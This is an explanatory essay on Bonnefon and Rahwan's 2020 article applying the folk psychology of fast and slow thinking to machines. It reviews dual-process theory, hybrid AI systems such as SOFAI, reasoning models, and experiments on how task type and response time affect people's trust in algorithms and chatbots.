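# Bonnefon and Rahwan's "Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow" (2020)

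## The article and the study of machine behaviour

*Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* is an opinion article by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it in December 2020, in a series called "Machine Behavior". Bonnefon and Rahwan review other people's studies and reason from them, without presenting new data, and they describe part of their work as speculation. They claim that machines do not think fast and slow in the sense that psychologists say people do. But they argue that the comparison still matters because it affects which machines engineers build, how designers present them, what regulators ask of them and how much users trust them.

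Both authors work on the border between psychology and computing. A staff profile from the Toulouse School of Economics, *Jean-François Bonnefon*, describes Bonnefon as a cognitive psychologist at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, known for work on moral preferences and the ethics of driverless cars. Rahwan took a doctorate in information systems at Melbourne, taught at the MIT Media Lab and now directs the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Iyad Rahwan*. The institute's list of publications shows them writing together from 2014, when they and others published a paper on analytical reasoning in social networks.

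### Two kinds of thinking

The article's title plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 bestseller in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presented dual-process theory to the general public. This family of theories divides human thinking into fast, intuitive processes and slow, deliberate ones. Kahneman gives an example of each in *Of 2 Minds*, an extract from the book. Someone who looks at a photograph of an angry woman immediately recognises her anger and expects harsh words, without trying to judge her mood. The same person immediately recognises 17 × 24 as a multiplication, but has to work out the answer, 408, in steps, holding one result in mind while calculating the next.

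Kahneman calls the two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2. System 1 runs all the time and supplies impressions. System 2 mostly accepts them, but takes over when a problem is too hard for intuition or an error seems likely. Kahneman admits that describing these as two "systems" with their own characters is shorthand that describes thinking without explaining it.

Specialists define the difference between intuitive and deliberate thinking more strictly. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend the distinction against critics who think a single kind of process can explain the same findings, but they don't defend any generic version of it. On their account, deliberate thinking is the kind that draws heavily on working memory (the small store in which people keep information while they use it) and lets people reason about hypothetical situations.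 Intuition is usually faster, but speed doesn't define the difference. Evans and Stanovich count it as a fallacy to conclude from a fast response that intuition produced it, so response time is poor evidence of how even a human reached an answer.

Bonnefon and Rahwan are interested in the folk theory of fast and slow thinking, meaning what ordinary people believe about it. They capitalize Fast Thinking and Slow Thinking when they mean the folk versions.

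### Machine behaviour as a field

The journal's series shares its name with a research programme that Rahwan and others had set out the year before. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review article in *Nature* with 23 authors, including Bonnefon, proposed a new field, "the scientific study of behaviour exhibited by intelligent machines". The field covers both simple and complex decision algorithms. The journal's series also covered related subjects. In *Mind Meets Machine*, Cross and Ramsey (2021) argue that the cognitive and brain sciences have much to offer the study of how people interact with social machines.

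Rahwan and colleagues observe that most of the people who study how intelligent machines behave also build them. These builders mainly want to know whether a system does its job, such as driving a car in bad weather or beating opponents at poker. A good score on such a test doesn't show what else the system does or how it affects the people around it.

Rahwan and colleagues give several reasons why the people who build a system often don't fully understand its behaviour, even though they wrote the code. The code that sets up and trains a model can be simple, but the trained model can be so complex that its makers struggle to interpret how it turns inputs into outputs. Flaws in the training data, or in how it was collected, show up as failures of the system. Where a mathematical solution exists, it can be too long for anyone to decipher. A system in use also interacts with people and other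 programs, and may change the conditions in which it operates, which makes its later behaviour even harder to predict. Companies keep much of the most widely used code and data secret, so outsiders can often observe only the inputs and outputs.

Secrecy is a less fundamental reason than complexity, because a company could end it by publishing its code and the complexity would remain. The 2019 paper makes a moderate claim, that source code "can provide insufficient predictive power". A year later, Bonnefon and Rahwan write that it is "no longer possible" to predict what machines will do from how people designed them. The earlier arguments don't support this stronger claim. Rahwan and colleagues mention progress in interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside trained models, and point out that scientists can take an AI system apart far more easily than most living things. The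 moderate claim is still enough to justify the programme, because if knowledge of the design leaves some important behaviour unpredicted, somebody has to observe it.

For a way of organising the observations, Rahwan and colleagues turn to ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of its founders, distinguished four questions that a full explanation of any behaviour must answer, and the *Nature* paper asks them of machines:

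- Mechanism: what produces the behaviour here and now? Early trading programs bought and sold according to simple rules.
- Development: how did this individual acquire it? A program that learns to maximise long-term profit can pick up peculiar short-term strategies from the market's response to its own past trades.
- Function: what does the behaviour achieve that makes it spread? Rivals reverse-engineer a successful trading strategy, or its developers take it with them to another company.
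- Evolution: what has history left behind? Early decisions about microprocessors still influence modern computing, and established kinds of algorithm make some later ones easier to reach than others.

The parallel between machines and animals is loose in places, especially when it comes to evolution. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas a software update can spread a change in one driverless car to millions of others. Machines also have designers who shape them for a purpose.

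Researchers can ask these questions at three scales. At the individual scale, they study one machine under different conditions or several machines under the same conditions, for example by submitting identical advertisements to several platforms. At the collective scale, they study how machines react to each other. The best-known cases are flash crashes, in which trading algorithms interact to produce a fall in prices that nobody intended. At the hybrid scale, they study people and machines together. People choose the algorithms and supply the data, the machines change what people see and do, and the changed behaviour becomes new data. Rahwan and colleagues see an urgent need to study such feedback loops outside the laboratory, and "Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow" is in effect a contribution at this scale.

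Later researchers have applied the behavioural approach to agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out actions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, build on the 2019 paper and try to organise the scattered findings, although they judge the founding works "largely conceptual or programmatic". Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, repeat the argument about design for these agents and add examples from other parts of AI in which systems with equal scores behaved differently. In one example, researchers restricted a controller's output to fully on or fully off. It matched conventional controllers on the standard benchmarks, but such extreme commands could damage physical hardware. This example supports the behavioural approach better than the general appeal to complexity does, because it identifies something specific that the usual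 tests missed.

### From human assistants to virtual ones

Bonnefon and Rahwan use virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa to explain how the folk psychology of thinking is relevant to a field that studies machines from the outside. Researchers could study these products through controlled experiments, varying the request and the context and recording how the assistant reacts. They would not have to assume that Siri thinks as a human assistant does, or even that knowing about human assistants would help. Rahwan and colleagues had already warned against excessive anthropomorphism, because machines may show forms of intelligence unlike those of any living thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, also distinguishes behaviour from thought, covering the behaviour of agents in one chapter and the step from behaviour to cognition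 in another.

Bonnefon and Rahwan add that it would still be a mistake to forget that human assistants inspired the virtual ones. Developers have some idea of what a human assistant is like, and if that idea guided their decisions, knowing it helps to explain the product. Users have an idea of this too, and if they apply it to the machine, it shapes what they expect and how they behave towards it. Their behaviour can in turn change the assistant.

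Suppose a development team believes a good secretary asks for clarification when an instruction is unclear, and builds an assistant that does so. Users who recognise the habit begin to give it the vague instructions they would give a secretary. The company trains the next version on these exchanges, and that version handles vague instructions differently. To explain its behaviour, a researcher would have to know something about the program and about what its developers and users believe about secretaries.

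The argument does not depend on whether the beliefs are true. A team with a mistaken idea of how secretaries work will build the mistake into the product, and users with a mistaken idea will still act on it. The article can therefore focus on the folk theory without addressing the scientific disputes about dual processes.

Bonnefon and Rahwan state the first two parts of the loop conditionally, and they describe no case in which anyone traced the whole loop. The developers' part is the easiest to document, because some engineers say in print what inspired them. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) present a system called Slow and Fast AI, which they openly modelled on the psychological theory. It has "fast" and "slow" problem-solvers and a supervising component that chooses between them. In their experiments, it made better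 decisions than either kind of solver alone, and made them more efficiently. Two of Fabiano's co-authors, Francesca Rossi and Andrea Loreggia, had used the analogy in a 2019 paper that Bonnefon and Rahwan cite.

Bonnefon and Rahwan base their account of users on experiments about trust, some of which tested how people react to signs such as the time an answer takes. Their claim that users in turn influence the machine has the least support, since they mention it in passing and cite nothing for it. It is plausible enough, though, as Rahwan and colleagues describe how product recommendation algorithms keep updating on customers' choices.

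### Four groups and one analogy

Bonnefon and Rahwan then apply this reasoning to one folk theory, the idea that people think fast and slow, and distinguish four groups who use it. Two of these groups develop machines. Engineers use the analogy when they select a programming technique. User experience designers, who decide how a product looks and responds to users, use it to influence how users perceive the machine.

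Regulators and ethicists, whom the article counts as a single group, are on the other side, along with end users. Regulators might encourage Slow Thinking in machines because they want explanations, and people associate explicit reasons with slow thought. Regulators and ethicists also have to consider whether a machine should be allowed to pretend to think in a way it does not. When the finished product hesitates, corrects itself or gives a reason, end users take this as a signal of how it is thinking and adjust their trust.

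The four groups focus on different aspects of the analogy, so the same machine can be classed as both fast and slow. An engineer may call a neural network fast because of how it processes information, while a designer makes the same network look slow by adding a pause and a list of reasons. Bonnefon and Rahwan expect these overlapping uses to produce machines whose behaviour conveys, or feigns, their own version of Fast or Slow Thinking. Most end users cannot see how a machine processes information, so they must judge it by signals such as the pause and the reasons.

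In their concluding remarks, Bonnefon and Rahwan compare these users with the scientists. Researchers adopted the methods of behavioural science because they could no longer tell from a machine's design what it would do. Bonnefon and Rahwan write that citizens are going through a similar change. Machines' abilities and inclinations have become mysterious to them, so they fall back on the mental tools they use to judge other people. But a researcher who experiments on Alexa can try to leave open how it thinks, while citizens rely on tools made for judging humans, who usually are thinking when they take a long time to answer.

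## What fast and slow thinking mean when said of a machine

Bonnefon and Rahwan draw three contrasts between Fast Thinking and Slow Thinking, the folk versions of intuition and deliberation. Slow Thinking takes time and handles only a little information at once, whereas Fast Thinking handles a lot with little effort. Slow Thinking follows explicit rules and its reasons can be stated, while Fast Thinking relies on opaque heuristics, or rules of thumb. Fast Thinking also makes errors because it relies too heavily on what is usual, normal or familiar, and Slow Thinking corrects these errors.

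A doctor who recognises measles at a glance is Thinking Fast in every sense. She takes in the whole rash at once, would struggle to explain how she knows, and may miss a rare disease that looks like a common one. A colleague who works through a checklist takes longer, but can point to the item that settled the diagnosis and may notice the rare disease. A machine, though, is often fast in some of these senses and slow in others.

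### What people believe about fast and slow thinking

Bonnefon and Rahwan suspect there may be several folk theories. Some people get their ideas from bestsellers such as Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink*, some from a lifetime of watching others think, and AI developers have their own rough version. The article doesn't call any of these beliefs right or wrong. Researchers can check folk physics against real physics because physicists broadly agree about how objects move, but they can't check folk theories of fast and slow thinking this way because psychologists don't broadly agree about dual-process theory.

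In 2020 Bonnefon and Rahwan knew of no systematic study of what the folk theory contains. They relied on experiments about metacognitive cues, the outward signs (such as time taken or apparent effort) from which people infer how someone is thinking. They assumed that these inferences reflect a folk theory of two kinds of thinking. In case that is wrong, they offered a weaker claim, that people project human cognition on to machines. The weaker claim still supports much of the practical argument, because a user can trust a hesitating chatbot on the grounds that hesitant people tend to be careful, without having a theory of two kinds of thinking. But it gives no reason to expect that a pause, a stated reason and a self-correction will all affect the user in related ways.

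*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) has since filled part of the gap. It reports 13 studies, 11 with about 3,000 people in total and two with language models. Participants read short descriptions of people facing complex reasoning tasks. One person follows their intuition and spends little time or effort, and another reflects deeply and spends a lot of both. The descriptions gave the person's past accuracy as very high or very low, or left it out. In most of the studies, participants then rated from 0 to 10 how good at reasoning the person was, how smart they were, and how far they would follow the person's advice.

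On average, participants rated the deliberate person higher at every level of accuracy. The gap was widest when they had no information about accuracy, which suggests that people partly treat deliberation as a sign of being right. But it remained when both people had the same record, even when both were described as scoring 95%. This is a little surprising, because someone who does equally well with less effort could easily seem cleverer. French and Indian participants showed the same preference. In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on a person to solve a problem, and 76.8% chose the accurate deliberator, while 21.6% chose the equally accurate intuitive person.

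De Neys and Raoelison also tested whether the preference itself requires deliberation. They gave some participants only 12 seconds to respond, or about six for a single rating, and in two studies participants also had to memorise a pattern of crosses. The preference survived, although in the most demanding version it shrank from 2.80 points to a still large 1.89 when participants had no information about accuracy. Ratings from ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 differed from the human averages by about half a point. Since language models learn from human writing, their agreement is mainly evidence that the preference is common in what people write.

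However, every description was of a person, so the studies don't show that people prefer a deliberate machine. People don't always react to a slow machine as they do to a slow person. De Neys and Raoelison also limit their conclusion to hard problems. They doubt that anyone admires slow deliberation about 5 + 5 or about the question "Do you love me?" The descriptions also combine intuition with speed and low effort, and never mention rules, stated reasons or corrections. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people value the two kinds of thinking than of what people think the two kinds consist of.

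### How engineers used the analogy

Bonnefon and Rahwan trace the engineers' version of the distinction to before the rise of machine learning, when AI researchers contrasted heuristic programs, which used quick-fire rules, with symbolic programs, which applied carefully chosen rules according to formal logic. The two kinds were never clearly separate. A program that searches for a logical proof has far too many possible steps to try, so its designers usually add heuristics that discard the unpromising ones. Engineers could also classify programs by task, calling theorem proving analytical and short-term motion planning heuristic, but a program for either task might use both methods.

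By 2020, developers tended to agree that machine learning, and especially deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), corresponded to Fast Thinking. A trained network processes a lot of information at once, cannot readily produce reasons for its outputs, and performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. Bonnefon and Rahwan point out that people who use this label often confuse training a model with applying it. Training a network on millions of captioned images can be very slow, and classifying a new image is quick. Engineers call both Fast, so the label evidently doesn't depend on speed.

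Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) propose to build on the analogy in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, but call it "a very loose parallel". They note that human intuition includes common sense and a basic grasp of cause and effect, which machine learning seemed to lack. They also ask whether a machine should deliberate about one thing at a time, as people do, when it could run several lines of reasoning at once.

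Researchers agreed less about what should count as Slow Thinking in a machine. Some wanted it to operate on a sparse network of concepts, which would help the machine give causal explanations and cope with unfamiliar situations. Some thought this required a symbolic model alongside the neural one, while others thought a suitably modified form of machine learning could do it.

Slow and Fast AI (SOFAI), the system that Fabiano and colleagues built, usually takes the hybrid approach. A fast solver, which relies only on past experience, starts automatically on each problem and passes its answer and a confidence level to a supervising component. The supervisor uses that confidence, the solver's record and a quality threshold to check whether the answer is good enough. If it isn't and there is time, the supervisor calls a slow solver, usually a symbolic program. Where a partly correct answer is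 acceptable, the supervisor first compares the expected improvement with the resources the slow solver would use.

In one test, SOFAI had to find its way across a grid while avoiding penalties. Fabiano and colleagues write that it beat both solvers on penalties, path length and time, but their figures show this only for penalties. SOFAI's average penalty was 156, against 208 for the slow solver and 622 for the fast one. Its paths were longer than the slow solver's. It took less than half as long as the slow solver, but nearly four times as long as the fast one.

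The second test used planning problems, with a language model as the "fast" solver. One of the "slow" symbolic planners, LPG, took 0.66 seconds on average, while the language model took 2.21. SOFAI with LPG solved every problem, as LPG did alone, but raised the share of optimal plans from 45.5% to 76.2%. The combination was useful even though its "slow" solver was faster than its "fast" one. Fabiano and colleagues had named the solvers for how they work, by experience or by reasoning.

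### Reasoning models and the dispute over Slow Thinking

Reasoning models have since strengthened the case for modified machine learning. Kang, Deng and colleagues explain in *First Try Matters* (2025) that language models first improved at hard problems by breaking them into intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rewarding them for answers that a program could verify as correct. These models generate long reasoning before they answer. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) concludes that the older view that AI could deliberate only when prompted "no longer holds", because models now deliberate as a learned disposition.

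Neither o1 nor DeepSeek-R1 needs a separate symbolic reasoner to do this. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) observes that recent language models have become better at logical reasoning even though they lack an explicit symbolic counterpart to human deliberation. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) counters that an exact check on each step cannot come from "more of the same generator". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* counts step-by-step generation as slow thinking, but also associates System 2 with the symbolic AI tools that a language model can use.

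The dispute had conflated producing a chain of reasoning with checking it exactly. Machine learning has turned out to be very good at producing the chain, but a conventional program is still the obvious choice for checking it wherever someone can specify what a correct answer is. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) divide the work this way in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*. Their version of SOFAI uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and replaces the symbolic slow solver with a reasoning model, but a conventional program still checks the answers.

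### Objections to the analogy

Dahlgren Lindström, Mackay and Dignum (2022), in *Thinking Fast And Slow In Human-Centered AI*, object that many AI papers cite Kahneman's book as a "token reference" and then ignore how psychologists define the two processes. They say that "fast" has become a synonym for "neural", and that AI researchers now overlook the autonomy of fast processes, which run without anyone deciding to start them. Their three-page paper announces a survey still in progress, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. The complaint about autonomy, at least, doesn't apply to SOFAI, because its fast solver starts automatically.

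Later papers support the charge that the terms are used loosely. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text piece by piece, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts a language model that answers directly under System 1. Both labels make sense, but the first is relative to a classifier that takes milliseconds and the second to a model that reasons at length.

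Some engineers accept that the term is loose but defend it anyway. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) uses "System 2 Thinking" as an umbrella term for extra computation when answering, comparable to the field's use of "learning", and concedes that the match with psychology is debated. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns inputs and outputs. This is reasonable as long as nobody draws further conclusions from the name, since extra computation doesn't by itself make a machine more transparent or less biased.

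Psychologists raise a problem that would remain even if engineers followed the definitions carefully. Bellini-Leite (2022), in *Dual Process Theory*, notes that theorists have given each kind of thinking about 20 properties, such as unconscious, automatic and parallel for one and conscious, controlled and serial for the other. With just six such pairs, a process could combine the properties in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the properties always went together, only two of these combinations would occur, all fast or all slow, so a single process with any of the other 62 would refute that claim. Bellini-Leite proposes keeping only a few defining properties and explaining why even those go together.

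*Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* reports that speed, low effort, automaticity and lack of awareness do not always occur together in people. De Neys had already argued, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), against the assumption that only deliberation can produce some responses. People can have fast, automatic intuitions that are logically sound, so, as *Emotion Beyond Bias* points out, automaticity does not imply error. This counts against the broad form of the scientific theory, and against engineers who expect a machine with one slow property to have the others. Bonnefon and Rahwan's argument about users is safer, because people can act on a folk theory even if it wrongly groups these properties together.

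### The same model in two modes

IBM's language model Granite 3.3 8B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Khandelwal and colleagues used it both ways, as a fast solver "without thinking" and as a slow one "with thinking". Suppose it has to fit five meetings, A to E, into three time slots. A, B and C all clash with one another, C also clashes with D, and D clashes with E. Without thinking, the model might just list a slot for each meeting. With thinking, it might first write that A, B and C need separate slots, that D can share with A and E with B, and then give the same list.

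By the clock, the extended mode is slower. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes one pass through the network. Roitman gives the standard formula for the probability of an output y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, given a prompt x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An answer of 20 tokens takes 20 passes, and 500 tokens of reasoning add 500 more passes of the same kind. In the formula, each new token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so the extended mode has more information available at each later step. Folk Slow Thinking is supposed to handle less at a time, so the extended mode is Slow in how long it takes but, if anything, Fast in how much information it can use at once.

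How the second contrast applies depends on whether one considers the output or the network that produces it. The extended mode's output looks Slow because it gives a reason for each choice, which a reader can check against the list of clashes. But the same opaque network produces those reasons, and nobody wrote a scheduling rule into it. The reasons also may not describe what led to the answer. The quick mode can give reasons too, if the user asks for them afterwards.

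The folk theory suggests that the extended mode starts with a hunch and then corrects it. Kang and colleagues looked for such corrections in eight reasoning models, not including Granite, on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point in the text where a model had arrived at a possible answer and checked whether the reflection that followed changed it. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The count leaves out any mistakes that a model fixed before reaching its first answer, so it shows only that reasoning models seldom overturn an answer once they have one, not that they rarely correct themselves.

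The quick mode can also correct itself when it is given feedback on its errors. Khandelwal and colleagues tested Granite in its quick mode on a harder version of the scheduling puzzle, colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. A program checked each attempt and sent back the errors. Granite solved more puzzles when it had more attempts, and improved most over the first five. With up to 15 attempts on networks of 25 points, it solved more than DeepSeek R1 8B, a reasoning model of similar size that worked without such feedback.

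## How the task and the response time affect trust in a machine

By 2020 most AI developers thought of machine learning as Fast Thinking. Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that most people still associated machines with folk Slow Thinking, the rigid application of logical rules or formulas with predictable results. They suggest this is why people trusted machines more to solve complex numerical problems than to recognise a good joke, hire a good employee or deal with emotions.

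### Matching the machine to the task

Their explanation depends on the difference between objective tasks, which involve facts that someone can measure, and subjective tasks, which are open to interpretation. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People think objective tasks need rules and explicit reasoning, and so call for Slow Thinking, while subjective tasks need intuition, and so call for Fast Thinking.
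2. People trust a machine with a task if they believe it can think in the way the task requires.
3. They used to believe that machines could only Think Slow, so they trusted them only with objective tasks.
4. They now hear a lot about "black-box" algorithms, and are getting used to the idea that machines can Think Fast too.

If this is true, people should begin to trust machines with subjective tasks as well. Bonnefon and Rahwan write that "we may be at a turning point" and expect people to be most willing to trust a machine that seems able to think both fast and slow.

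The main evidence comes from research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann report four laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. In one field study, they ran four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. According to their summary, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), 2.1% clicked on the human adviser and 0.5% on the algorithm for dating advice. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no difference.

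A click is a weak measure of trust, because someone may find an algorithmic matchmaker unromantic without doubting its ability. But a further experiment makes the idea of matching more convincing. A Boston University summary, also called *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), describes two more advertisements for algorithmic dating advice. One simply mentioned the algorithm, and the other added the claim that quantifiable data are the best basis for choosing whom to date. The algorithm was the same in both, but more people clicked on the second advertisement, which made dating seem suited to an algorithm.

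Castelo and colleagues also changed how people saw the algorithm. They gave participants an algorithm's prediction of a stock index and told some that stock prices depend on numerical indicators (the "objective" version) and others that they depend on feelings and intuition (the "subjective" version). When they presented the algorithm as not very human-like, reliance on it was 0.41 in the objective version and 0.22 in the subjective one. Among participants who first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, reliance was 0.40 and 0.36, and the gap was no longer significant.

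Bonnefon and Rahwan take this as evidence that people who learn that machines can Think Fast start to trust them with subjective tasks. But the participants read about what algorithms can do, not how they do it. Someone who learns that algorithms compose music might conclude that they have something like intuition, or just that they are more capable than expected. Castelo and colleagues themselves point out that algorithms may do these things very differently from humans. Readers of news stories about black boxes, on the other hand, learn that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning, which gives them little reason to think it understands feelings.

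A better test would describe an algorithm with the same abilities and record to some people as applying explicit rules and to others as taking in everything at once. The experiment shows that trust can extend to subjective tasks, but without such a test it is only weak evidence that a belief in Fast Thinking is the cause. Castelo and colleagues also found that people rely more on algorithms they already know, so familiarity might extend trust to more tasks regardless of what people believe about how machines think.

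### Later evidence on subjective tasks

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons for preferring a human. People may believe that humans are better at the task, or may simply dislike using an algorithm. In Antoniou's model, the total aversion is:

aversion = [τ_q / (τ_q + τ_η)] × (μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

Here μ_H and μ_A are the average abilities that people expect of humans and algorithms, and c_H and c_A measure how much they dislike using each. The fraction depends on how precise people's prior beliefs about quality are (τ_q) relative to the evidence in front of them (τ_η). As the evidence becomes more precise, the fraction approaches zero, so expected ability stops mattering and only the dislike remains. A belief that machines cannot Think Fast would be a belief about ability, so if Bonnefon and Rahwan are right, aversion should be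 strongest where people cannot easily tell whether an answer is good.

Antoniou asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and paid them £0.50 for each right judgement. Some participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got questions about policy or opinion. Antoniou attributed the same answers to economists, to AI chatbots or to no source. Participants did not significantly favour the economists on either set of questions.

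This is a problem for any claim that people always distrust machines with judgement, but less of a problem for Castelo's findings about dating. Each of Antoniou's "subjective" questions had one correct answer, set by a 70% consensus among academic economists. Participants could also read the answer before judging it, whereas the people who saw the Facebook advertisements had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice. Antoniou tested whether the two sources were practically equivalent only for the mathematical questions, and allowed a fairly wide margin of 1.5 votes on a scale from −5 to +5. A modest aversion on the other questions could have gone unnoticed. A 2024 study by Schaap and colleagues challenges Castelo's findings more directly. Antoniou cites it as finding little aversion in finance and dating, the two areas that Castelo and colleagues had advertised.

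Other results suggest the opposite. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports on research in which people judged creative writing more harshly if they believed that AI had produced it, a bias that seemed very hard to overcome. Readers had by then heard a great deal about machines that write, so exposure alone had not removed the bias. But liking a poem is different from trusting a machine with a decision, and the studies used tasks and measures too different for their results to show a trend. Testing the conjecture, which was about a change over time, would require asking similar people the same question every few years.

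### Time and effort as signs of thought

Once people believe that a machine might use either Fast or Slow Thinking, they need a way to tell which it is using. Bonnefon and Rahwan name time and effort as the main metacognitive cues to Slow Thinking in humans.

People interpret these cues differently depending on the situation. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) review some examples in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. Critcher and colleagues (2013) described two people who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it. Participants thought the one who decided slowly was less dishonest, apparently because hesitation suggested an inner conflict. Kruger and colleagues (2004) showed participants two paintings by one artist and said that one had taken 18 hours and the other four. Participants took the longer time as a sign of effort, and rated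 a painting more highly when they believed it had taken 18 hours.

People seem to want an amount of thought that fits the problem. According to Efendić and colleagues' summary, Kupor and colleagues (2014) found that people thought a more thoughtful decision was better when the decision was difficult. When it was easy, they generally thought the more thoughtful decision was worse, although this difference was not always statistically significant. This is consistent with De Neys and Raoelison, who found a preference for deliberate reasoners but limit it to hard problems.

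Efendić and colleagues then ran seven studies, with 1,928 participants, to test whether people interpret a machine's response time in the same way. In most of the studies, participants imagined a job such as forecasting sales, and received predictions from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast. They learned whether each prediction had come quickly ("immediately", for instance) or slowly ("after a long pause"), but did not have to wait for it themselves.

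In Study 3, 486 people rated the accuracy of such predictions from 1 to 7. On average, they gave a colleague's slow predictions 4.85 and the fast ones 3.34, but they rated an algorithm's fast predictions slightly higher (4.91) than its slow ones (4.69). They rated even the algorithm's slow predictions far above the colleague's fast ones. Slowness helped the colleague's ratings almost seven times as much as it harmed the algorithm's (1.51 points against 0.22), although the paper's title emphasises the harm to algorithms. The standardised effect sizes were 0.85 for the colleague and 0.14 for the algorithm, the latter below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

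The penalty for slow predictions grew as people gained experience with the algorithm. In Study 5, participants saw twelve real football predictions, either all fast or all slow. The slow ones scored 0.44 points lower on the first match and 0.78 lower on the last. Study 7 gave the response times in seconds, roughly 1 to 3 for fast predictions and 11 to 13 for slow ones. The 200 participants each chose three predictions, with a small bonus for any that came true, and 63.5% of their choices were fast. Slowness can therefore noticeably affect how people judge an algorithm, but the effect isn't always negative. In an additional study, Efendić and colleagues described the adviser as having average expertise, and participants rated slow predictions as more accurate whether they came from a human or an algorithm.

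### Two explanations of the asymmetry

Bonnefon and Rahwan suggest that people judge the response times of humans and machines on different scales, just as 15 years is a short life for a human and a long one for a dog. Fifteen seconds of thought might look like Fast Thinking in a human but Slow Thinking in a machine, and 15 minutes might look like Slow Thinking in a human but a breakdown in a machine. Researchers who compare the two at the same response time may therefore be comparing a human who appears to be thinking carefully with a machine that appears to be broken.

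This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't fit most of Efendić's studies very well. Before Study 7, participants read only about "a long pause", with no number of seconds, so they could imagine one that was long for an algorithm. If people admire Slow Thinking in machines when the timescale suits a machine, the slow algorithm should have gained some trust. The lifespan comparison can explain why it lost trust only if participants imagined a pause long enough to suggest a fault.

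Efendić and colleagues think that the perceived difficulty of the task matters more. In Study 3, 81% of participants asked about humans said sales forecasting was difficult, while 79% of those asked about algorithms said it was easy. In both cases, participants thought that slow predictions had taken more effort. Greater perceived effort was associated with higher accuracy ratings for humans, but the two were unrelated for algorithms. Kupor's findings would suggest this result, since people get little credit for working hard on an easy task.

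Difficulty explains why the algorithm's effort didn't raise its ratings, but not why slow predictions were rated slightly lower than fast ones. Efendić and colleagues speculate that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, which is close to the malfunction that Bonnefon and Rahwan describe. Both explanations may be right, since they account for different parts of the result.

Study 4 used two experiments, with 100 people each, to test directly whether a task's difficulty changes how people judge slow predictions. Participants learned that the adviser had nine or ten useful pieces of information, which made the prediction easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. Averaged over humans and algorithms, slow predictions seemed more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they seemed less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other.

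Efendić and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that response time has a similar effect for humans and algorithms once difficulty is explicit. Slowness still helped the human adviser but had no significant effect for the algorithm, and the difference between the two remained significant in both experiments. With about 50 people judging each kind of adviser, the experiments were also too small to show whether difficulty worked the same way for both. Because Study 4 described fast and slow responses only in words, without times in seconds, it leaves the question of time scales open.

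### Waiting for a chatbot

Chatbots are a harder case for both explanations, because people ask them for advice and creative work as well as calculations. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States use a GPT-4o chatbot to write things, such as a slogan, or to get advice, such as on a friend's career change. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first word, then wrote at a fixed speed. Unlike Efendić's participants, these people sat through the delays. They saw only a pulsing cursor, with no message that the system was thinking.

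Participants rated the chatbot's answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The wait did not significantly change their trust in the information or how they used the chatbot. Tan and colleagues tested seven quality ratings, so one or two could have differed by chance. With a strict correction for this, the thoughtfulness result would be borderline significant and the usefulness result would no longer be significant.

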